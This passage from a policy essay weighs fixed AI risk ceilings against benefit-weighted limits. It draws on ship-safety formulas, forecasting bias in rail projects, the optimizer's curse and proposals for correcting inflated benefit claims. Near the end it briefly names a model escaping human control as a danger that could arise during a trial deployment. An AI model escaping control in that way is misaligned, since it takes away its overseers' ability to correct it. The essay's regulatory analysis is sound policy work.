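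| Risk thresholds should draw on the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Participants disagreed most strongly with the last statement, which describes the present situation fairly well. They agreed, at 1.44, that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold, intentionally or not.

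Participants wanted a threshold for unacceptable risk but rejected a single one, probably because they wanted several. They supported separate thresholds for harms such as deaths and economic damage, which need different units.

Their support for cost-benefit analysis was mild, about halfway between neutral and "somewhat agree", and no stronger than their support for borrowing limits from other industries. The statement was also about how to set a threshold. Someone could agree with it and still want the resulting limit to stay fixed when a company argues that its newest model is unusually valuable. The survey therefore gives some support to considering benefits when setting a ceiling, but provides little evidence about a benefit-weighted limit that companies apply case by case.

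The experts did not clearly favor strict enforcement of a ceiling either. Their mean rating was 0.00 for the statement that risk estimates are too unreliable for a rule such as "if an AI system exceeds a risk threshold, it may not be deployed". It was much higher, at 1.49, for the statement that a company should examine a model more closely if it exceeds a threshold.

Schuett and colleagues invited a non-random sample of 379 people, mostly from an expert network at the OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries, and fewer than half took part. The survey also had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea at all, which may have nudged people towards supporting them.

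### The Oxford memo: harm first, benefits later

In the University of Oxford memo *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) summarize a meeting of experts on how to sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards for each tier fixed in advance. They agree that benefits should count in principle, because withholding a model has downsides too. If a model is very useful, it might be released with weaker safeguards than its tier normally requires, or even despite a high risk.

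But Caputo and colleagues think standards should focus on harm until researchers can measure benefits and compare them with risks. Most of AI's benefits are spread thinly across society and hard to trace to one model. Nobody can predict how much a particular system will help to cure cancer, and it is unclear how much economic growth would make up for the expected deaths from a terrorist attack.

Defenders of benefit weighting can object that the risks are hard to measure too. The memo allows rough scenarios in place of numbers when a danger can't be quantified, and a company could describe benefits the same way.

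The case for leaving benefits out is stronger when companies do the estimating, because nobody can disprove an inflated estimate of benefits that can't be measured. But the memo doesn't specify how good the measurements would have to become before benefits could count. Without such a standard, companies could declare the measurement problem solved as soon as they had an impressive forecast.

Caputo and colleagues allow companies to weigh the cost of safety. In one version of their proposal, a company could choose any combination of safeguards that brought the risk down to a level society accepts. If one filter cut misuse by 10% for $500,000 and another did the same for $100,000, the company could buy the cheaper one. A regulator could still insist on some measures whatever they cost, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. British nuclear operators can similarly consider costs once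 the risk is below a ceiling that they don't control.

Governments and public debate would determine the acceptable level of risk, because companies shouldn't "simply dictate to society how much risk they are exposed to". The survey's participants broadly agreed, but the survey and the memo weren't independent. Schuett and two survey co-authors also worked on the memo, as did three co-authors of the SaferAI study. Their shared preference for explicit limits and outside control represents one well-informed school of thought.

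### MIRI's proposal to weigh benefits and stop

Some of the harshest critics of AI development would let companies weigh benefits against risks, because they expect the risks to be greater. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued for years that superintelligence would probably be disastrous. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who write for MIRI but don't speak for all of it, want developers to estimate the total risk of what they are doing and halt "any approach whose estimated risk exceeds expected benefits".

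Taken literally, this is the break-even rule, and it closely resembles Anthropic's current aim of making benefits exceed costs. The two lead to different results because they use different estimates. Collman and colleagues think disaster would be the most likely outcome if anyone built superintelligence with today's understanding. At a 90% chance of catastrophe, for example, success would have to be at least nine times as good as the catastrophe would be bad.

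Under most frameworks, companies list known dangers and test for each one. Collman and colleagues want the risk estimate to also include what companies tend to leave out, such as dangers nobody has thought of, tests that miss a dangerous ability, and safeguards that fail. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its 2025 commitments on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues criticize this because they think ignorance should raise the estimate of total risk. They would have accepted an argument that the risk of catastrophe from persuasion was below some stated percentage.

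Companies would have to publish these estimates, along with the risk they are willing to accept and their reasons. If they relied on benefits, they would also have to publish how large and how likely they expected those benefits to be. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid an honest calculation because it would show an unacceptable risk "whether or not upsides are taken into account". They argue that other people could criticize and improve a published estimate even if, as companies could object, any such number would be a guess.

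MIRI's proposal would be strict only for people who share MIRI's view of the odds and don't expect too much from success. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, a good outcome is worth 34 times what people would lose in a bad one. A developer who accepted those assumptions could adopt MIRI's rule unchanged, concede a 90% chance of extinction and still go ahead. Under a ceiling of one in a million, a developer who conceded that chance would have to stop.

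## How optimistic forecasts of AI's benefits raise a benefit-weighted limit

International guidelines on ship safety allow a passenger ship to pose more risk if it earns more money. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, uses a method that Norway submitted in 2000. *Societal risk and societal benefits* (Skjong and Eknes, 2002) also outlines this method, which is a rare example of a benefit-weighted limit written as a formula. A similar formula for AI would let a company loosen its own limit by forecasting higher earnings, without making its models any safer.

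### The formula for ships

The method starts with an industry that people already consider safe enough and divides the deaths it causes by its economic output. Multiplying this ratio, *q*, by a ship's yearly revenue, *R*, gives the average number of deaths a year that the ship may cause:

tolerated deaths per year = *q* × *R*.

DNV GL (2015), a company that certifies ships, updated the figures for the European Maritime Safety Agency. It used the airlines' ratio of deaths to passenger revenue. In 2012, air accidents killed 414 people and airlines earned about $561 billion from passengers, which comes to 0.73 deaths per $1 billion. The limit for a ferry that carries 1,000 passengers and earns $50 million a year is therefore 0.0365 deaths a year, or about one every 27 years.

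DNV GL then converts this average into limits for accidents of different sizes, with an upper limit ten times above it and a lower limit ten times below. For accidents that kill at least 100 people on this ferry, a probability above 1 in 2,000 a year is intolerable and one below 1 in 200,000 is negligible.

There are good reasons to let the limit rise with the size of the business. A single limit for all ships would be too strict for large ones, and owners might replace a large ship with several small ones that were more dangerous in total. When Dutch authorities applied their limit for industrial sites to the area around Schiphol airport, the risk far exceeded it. DNV GL concluded that the limit didn't suit an airport, rather than that Schiphol's risk was unacceptable.

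Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen (2015), in *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry*, point out that few industries besides shipping consider benefits so consistently when they limit accidents with many deaths. Even so, they recommend treating the results as guidelines. The owner of a ship over the limit should look for affordable safety improvements but doesn't have to stop sailing it.

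The 2015 update shows how much the result depends on revenue.

| | Original method | 2015 update |
|---|---|---|
| Airline deaths per $1 billion of revenue | 5.1 | 0.73 |
| Ferry ticket revenue per passenger place per year | $8,200 | $50,000 |
| Tolerated deaths a year per million passenger places | 42 | 37 |

Airlines had become seven times safer per dollar, so a ferry with the same revenue would have faced a limit seven times stricter. But DNV GL's estimate of ferry revenue had risen sixfold, which cancelled almost all of the improvement. (DNV GL's text mentions lower revenue per passenger, but its own figures show an increase.)

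### The same formula for an AI company

Suppose a regulator applied this method to AI developers with an invented ratio of 1 death per $1 billion. A developer that earns $50 billion a year could cause up to 50 expected deaths a year. If the only danger were a disaster that would kill a million people, its probability could be at most 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000, a year.

Now suppose the developer persuades the regulator to use its forecast for a few years ahead, when it expects to earn $500 billion. The limit rises tenfold, although the model and its safeguards have not changed.

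| Revenue the regulator credits | Tolerated deaths a year | Highest yearly chance of a disaster killing a million | Highest yearly chance of a disaster killing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 160 million |
| $500 billion | 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 16 million |
| $110 trillion, roughly the whole world economy | 110,000 | 11% | 1 in 73,000 |

For extinction, the formula is stricter than many of the limits people have proposed for AI. Even a developer credited with the output of the whole world economy couldn't take the 2% risk that Scott Aaronson would accept, because the tolerated deaths rise only in proportion to revenue, which has a practical maximum. Bostrom's calculation has no such maximum because it counts centuries of extra life.

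Revenue leaves out much of the good AI might do, so a developer could fairly ask the regulator to count the benefit of a cure that saves a million lives but earns the company little. If the regulator agrees, it has to rely on a forecast of how many lives the cure will save, and that forecast has no obvious upper limit.

Limits for ships avoid most of this problem because DNV GL took ferry revenue from operators' annual reports. One oil and gas company scales its limits by the value of its assets instead. DNV GL prefers this method because asset values are less sensitive to market fluctuations, but it would work badly for an AI company whose stock market value is mostly a forecast of future profits.

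### Honest optimism

Forecasts of benefits can be too high even when the forecaster is trying to be accurate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team of academics and teachers who were writing a school curriculum in Israel. Everyone on the team guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed. He realized that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he thought this team was slightly worse than average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools hardly used the curriculum.

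The expert had known about the other teams when he made his first guess but hadn't used the information. Kahneman calls this the inside view, in which people picture the steps of their own project and estimate how long each will take. In the outside view, they look at what happened to similar projects.

An AI researcher who imagines a model discovering a cancer drug may take the inside view in the same way. The researcher can picture the model reading the literature, proposing a molecule and predicting its effects, but the many ways the drug could fail are harder to picture, such as a side effect that appears only after thousands of patients have taken it. The whole sequence can be unlikely even when each step seems likely. If a cure requires six independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is about 26%.

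### Deliberate overstatement: rail and road forecasts

Some forecasters exaggerate because a high forecast helps them get approval. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl looked for evidence of this in *How (in)accurate are demand forecasts in public works projects?* (2005). They studied 210 transport projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998 at a total cost of about $59 billion. For each project, they compared actual traffic in the first year of operation with the forecast available when officials decided to build, or the nearest later forecast if no such forecast existed.

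| | Rail (25 projects) | Road (183 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average actual traffic compared with forecast | 51% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Projects with traffic more than 20% below forecast | 84% | 21% |
| Projects with traffic more than 20% above forecast | None | 28% |

The rail figures leave out two German projects with unusually high traffic. If those projects are included, rail traffic was 40% below forecast on average instead of 51%.

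Road forecasts were often wrong, but they erred in both directions, as honest mistakes usually would. Rail forecasts were almost always too high, and they didn't improve over 30 years, which was long enough for forecasters to notice and correct an honest mistake. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that rail projects usually compete harder for public money, so their supporters gain more by exaggerating.

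They also collected explanations for the errors, mostly from project managers and researchers. Deliberately slanted forecasts were the second most common explanation for rail but not a main one for roads. This evidence is only suggestive, because people don't always know or admit why a forecast was wrong. Some politicians wanted to move passengers from cars to trains, and planners may have adjusted their forecasts to fit the policy without intending to deceive anyone.

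Overstated benefits do more damage when the same people understate the costs. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) puts the average cost overrun for rail at 45%. Suppose planners promise a railway with benefits worth twice its cost. If its benefits are proportional to its passengers, and the passenger and cost forecasts are both wrong by the average amount, the actual benefits will be about two-thirds of the actual cost.

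A benefit-weighted limit on AI would be open to the same combination of overstated benefits and understated risks. A company that doubled its forecast of the benefits and halved its estimate of the risk would quadruple its apparent ratio of benefit to risk. AI developers compete for investment and customers, much as rail promoters compete for public money, so they have a similar reason to be optimistic. Investors can sue a company that misleads them about its earnings, and they may sell their shares if it keeps missing its targets. A company that forecasts that AI will cure cancer within ten years runs much less risk of either.

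### Selection: why approved projects disappoint

Forecasts can mislead a regulator even if they are right on average. Some will be too high by chance and others too low, and the regulator will mostly approve projects with high forecasts. Smith and Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in 2006, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) recounts.

Suppose the true benefits of AI models vary around an average *m*, with a standard deviation of *τ*. Each forecast *F* equals a model's true benefit *B* plus a random error with a standard deviation of *σ*. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true benefit after seeing the forecast is

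E[*B* | *F*] = *m* + (*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)) × (*F* − *m*).

The regulator should believe this fraction of the difference between the forecast and the average. If the errors are as large as the real differences between models (*σ* = *τ*), the fraction is one half. In that case, if a model seems to be worth $500 billion and the average is $100 billion, the regulator should expect half of the extra $400 billion to be error.

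| Size of forecast errors | Share of the difference to believe | Expected true benefit of a $500 billion forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Half the real spread of benefits | 80% | $420 billion |
| Equal to it | 50% | $300 billion |
| Twice as large | 20% | $180 billion |

At a limit of 1 death per $1 billion of benefit, a regulator who took a $500 billion forecast literally would allow 500 expected deaths a year. If forecast errors vary as much as the true benefits do, the expected benefit would be only $300 billion, which would justify 300 expected deaths a year. The regulator might also approve a model that would cause 300 expected deaths a year because its forecast benefit is $300 billion, even though its expected benefit would be only $200 billion. The company would need a forecast of $500 billion to justify that risk.

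The more forecasts there are, the more the highest one tends to overstate the benefit. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, when all options are equally good, the highest of three estimates will be about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average, and the highest of 30 about two. Suppose 30 companies each plan a model truly worth $100 billion, and their forecast errors have a standard deviation of $50 billion. The most optimistic company will expect about $200 billion on average, twice the true benefit. If each company sets a benefit-weighted limit using its own forecast, the most optimistic company will tolerate the most risk, even though its model is no better than the others.

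The same thing happens at technology companies that test many small changes to their products. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that experiments chosen for launch often have inflated effect estimates. The inflation is worst when the experiments are too small to measure an effect well. These experiments are randomized trials, which provide far better evidence than most forecasts of what AI will do for medicine.

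Even a regulator with a fixed ceiling will tend to approve models whose risk happens to have been underestimated. A regulator with a benefit-weighted limit will tend to approve models with both underestimated risks and overestimated benefits, since both errors make a model look better.

### Economic forecasts and measured productivity

In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could raise the world's yearly output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion, over ten years. It also estimated that AI could raise annual American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for a decade, once most businesses were using it.

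The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that companies could profitably use AI for tasks making up about 4.6% of the economy within ten years, and that doing so would cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. He expected total output to rise by roughly 1%. He left out revolutionary scientific discoveries by AI, which he thought unlikely to have much effect within ten years.

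If Acemoglu's forecast of 1% applied worldwide, the benefit would be roughly $1 trillion a year. A limit of 1 expected death per $1 billion would then allow AI as a whole to cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 7,000 under the Goldman Sachs forecast. Neither forecast came from an AI developer, so the gap mostly reflects uncertainty about the technology.

Productivity figures for 2025 and 2026 can't show which forecast is more accurate. American productivity grew faster in 2025 than it typically did in the 2010s, but growth had already picked up by 2024, when few businesses used AI for much of their work. The extra 1.5 points a year that Goldman Sachs forecast should eventually be easy to see, but Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07 points a year would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Goldman Sachs's forecast also covers the decade after AI is widely adopted, so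 after several slow years its supporters could say that the decade hadn't begun.

### Forecasts for science and medicine

Dario Amodei made much bolder predictions for medicine in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. The results might include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026, which would put the five-year mark at about 2031 at the earliest.

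Nobody knows yet whether he was right. But under a benefit-weighted limit, a company could use such a prediction to justify taking a risk now, several years before anyone could check it. If the cures then failed to appear, the regulator could lower the limit for future models, but people would already have borne the risk.

Working scientists report more modest benefits. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

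Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week, a substantial saving, although scientists may not estimate their own time accurately. The growing backlog suggests that saving a sixth of researchers' time won't produce cures a sixth faster. If AI makes it easy to propose drugs but laboratories can't test them any faster, most proposals will wait to be tested. A forecast that assumes every stage of research speeds up equally would then overstate the benefit.

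People also disagree about what AI will achieve, even when they agree about what it can do now. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of the employees who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups had similar views of AI's existing abilities.

The employees may well be right, since they see unreleased models and know how quickly their own work is changing. However, people who expect great things from AI are more likely to join an AI company, and many employees would gain financially if their company succeeded. A limit that used the employees' forecasts could be much looser than one that used the public's, even if both groups agreed about the risk.

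### When forecasts were too low

Forecasts have also badly underestimated what AI can do. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

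AI then went from answering competition questions to solving several famous open problems in 2026. A regulator who had routinely discounted forecasts of AI's mathematical abilities would have made those forecasts less accurate. These results also make Acemoglu's decision to leave out scientific breakthroughs look riskier than it did in 2024.

However, AI's abilities take time to produce benefits. A computer can check a proof in minutes or hours, while a new drug still has to go through years of trials in people. AI's abilities should therefore produce results fastest in mathematics, and medicine may lag far behind. Faster progress can also raise the danger, because a model that learns biology sooner than anyone predicted may help both doctors and terrorists sooner. A company that raises its forecast of the benefits because of faster progress should reconsider its risk estimate at the same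 time.

### Understating the risk instead

The main defense of benefit weighting is that a fixed ceiling has a similar weakness. A company can't loosen a fixed ceiling by exaggerating the benefits, but it can still pass by understating the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk estimates for AI are so uncertain and subjective that a company could produce the number it wanted and make it look plausible.

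A little dishonesty could make a risk estimate far too low. Suppose an attack with a biological weapon requires five steps, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, and a company multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If it understates each probability by a third, the result will be 87% too low, yet each estimate could still look reasonable to a reviewer.

Experience may also correct risk estimates less than it corrects benefit forecasts. If a company forecasts revenue of $500 billion and earns $50 billion, the error will be obvious. But if it estimates the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.1% when the true risk is 2%, there is still an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and the company could cite those years as evidence that it was right.

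This is a strong objection to relying on a ceiling alone, but a weaker argument for benefit weighting, because a benefit-weighted limit needs a risk estimate too. Suppose a model carries a 2% risk and its benefits justify only 1%. The company could meet a benefit-weighted limit by halving its risk estimate, by doubling its forecast of the benefits, or by raising the forecast by 41% and cutting the risk estimate by 29%. Two small distortions may be harder to spot than one large one. Under a fixed ceiling of 1%, the company could only halve its risk estimate.

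A ceiling may give companies more reason to understate risk, since the risk estimate alone determines whether they meet it. How much more depends on where the ceiling is set. To get a 2% risk under a ceiling of one in a million, a company would have to understate the risk by a factor of 20,000. Some companies might try, but reviewers should find so large an understatement easier to catch than one by a factor of two.

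Regulators can also check parts of a risk estimate before a release, for example by testing whether a model gives useful instructions for growing a virus, but no similar test can show that the model will help cure cancer. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates, or require more assessors from different backgrounds and from outside the company. They also suggest assigning each step of an attack to a different assessor. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust the estimate to bring the total risk under a limit.

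### Ways to correct inflated benefits

A regulator that wants to weigh benefits could correct the forecasts in at least five ways. The table applies each to a developer that earns $50 billion and forecasts $500 billion, with 1 death allowed per $1 billion. The amounts are invented to show how the methods work, except those for the first correction.

| Correction | Benefit credited | Tolerated deaths a year |
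|---|---|---|
| None | $500 billion | 500 |
| Count only demonstrated benefits | $50 billion | 50 |
| Count only benefits that need the new model, here 40% | $200 billion | 200 |
| Use an independent estimate, here $150 billion | $150 billion | 150 |
| Apply a standard discount, here one half | $250 billion | 250 |
| Cap the tolerated deaths, here at 100 | $500 billion | 100 |

Counting only demonstrated benefits is the hardest method to manipulate, and it is close to what maritime regulators do with ferry revenue. But a new kind of model has no demonstrated benefits, so a strict version of this rule would allow no risk from the first model able to design vaccines, however good it was. The regulator could allow a small trial and extend it if the benefits appeared, much as accelerated drug approval relies on later studies to confirm a benefit. That wouldn't work for a danger that could arise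 during the trial, such as a model escaping human control.

Past revenue can also be a poor measure of benefit. If a company wins $20 billion of business from a competitor with an equally good product, its revenue rises by $20 billion but society gains almost nothing. The formula would still let the company impose 20 more expected deaths a year, and the total risk could rise unless the regulator also lowered the competitor's limit.

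The regulator could instead count only the benefits that require the risky model, as Lipsitch and Inglesby proposed for flu research. Suppose a new general-purpose model would lead to a cancer drug in 2032, and a safer, specialized model would lead to the same drug in 2034. The regulator should then credit the general-purpose model only with making the drug available two years earlier.

This correction could remove much of the case for the riskiest systems, since many popular examples of AI's benefits don't obviously need superintelligence. Its weakness is that it requires predicting what would happen without the model. A company would be tempted to count its competitors' future models when estimating its added risk but ignore them when claiming benefits. A regulator should insist on the same assumption for both. If a competitor would release a similar model a month later, the company can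 subtract most of the risk but claim only about a month's worth of the benefits. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report at least counted only the benefits the company added to those of its competitors, though it barely quantified them.

With independent estimates, the people who profit from the forecasts would no longer make them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend that bodies such as national audit offices review transport forecasts and that governments publish both the forecasts and the reviews. They also want public hearings where people can challenge the forecasts. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes something similar for losses. The US government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

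Carpenter's proposal would improve only the risk side of the comparison unless somebody did the same for benefits. Independence also doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. Gryphon Scientific had no stake in the flu experiments it assessed but still couldn't quantify their benefits, and independent economists have disagreed about AI's effect on output by a factor of seven. A government free to choose among such estimates could pick the one that gave the result it wanted. It would help to appoint the forecasters and decide how to combine their estimates before anyone saw them.

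A standard discount would be simpler. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting, which turns Kahneman's outside view into a procedure. Planners find a group of similar past projects, compare their results with the forecasts, and adjust the new forecast accordingly. Since rail traffic was about half of what forecasters predicted, a city planning a railway might start by halving its forecast.

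Mudd and colleagues use a related method at Meta. They learn from many past experiments how large real effects tend to be, then move surprising new estimates towards that typical size. They adjust each estimate according to the details of its experiment, correcting weak evidence more heavily than strong evidence. *Valuing Winners* adds that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker needs to know. A regulator can choose the best of several models just by ranking them, but to set a benefit-weighted limit it needs to know how large the chosen model's benefit is, so an inflated estimate matters even if that model is the best.

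It isn't clear which past projects resemble advanced AI, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit that a suitable comparison group is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. An adjustment based on railways would halve the forecast, one based on roads would raise it slightly, and one based on AI's record in mathematics might raise it a lot. Companies could also learn to anticipate the adjustment. If they knew that the regulator halved every forecast, they could double theirs, which would put honest companies at a disadvantage. A regulator could discourage this by tracking the accuracy of each company's forecasts and applying larger discounts to companies that had overpromised.

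A cap limits the damage from all these errors but doesn't correct them. Once the limit for the developer in the table reaches the cap of 100 expected deaths a year, the developer gains nothing by raising its forecast from $100 billion to $500 billion or $5 trillion, so the regulator has to be accurate only about smaller benefits, which are usually easier to measure. Below the cap, a developer can still raise its limit by exaggerating. A model truly worth $20 billion would be allowed up to 100 expected deaths a year if its developer convinced the regulator that it was worth $100 billion.

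The cap would also block some models that were worth the risk. If a model would save 10,000 lives a year and cause 200 expected deaths, a cap of 100 would keep it off the market until its developer made it safer. A regulator might accept that loss because it can't reliably tell such a model from one with an inflated benefit forecast. The developer would have strong reasons both to improve its safeguards and to report 99 expected deaths instead of 200, so the risk estimate would still need independent checks.
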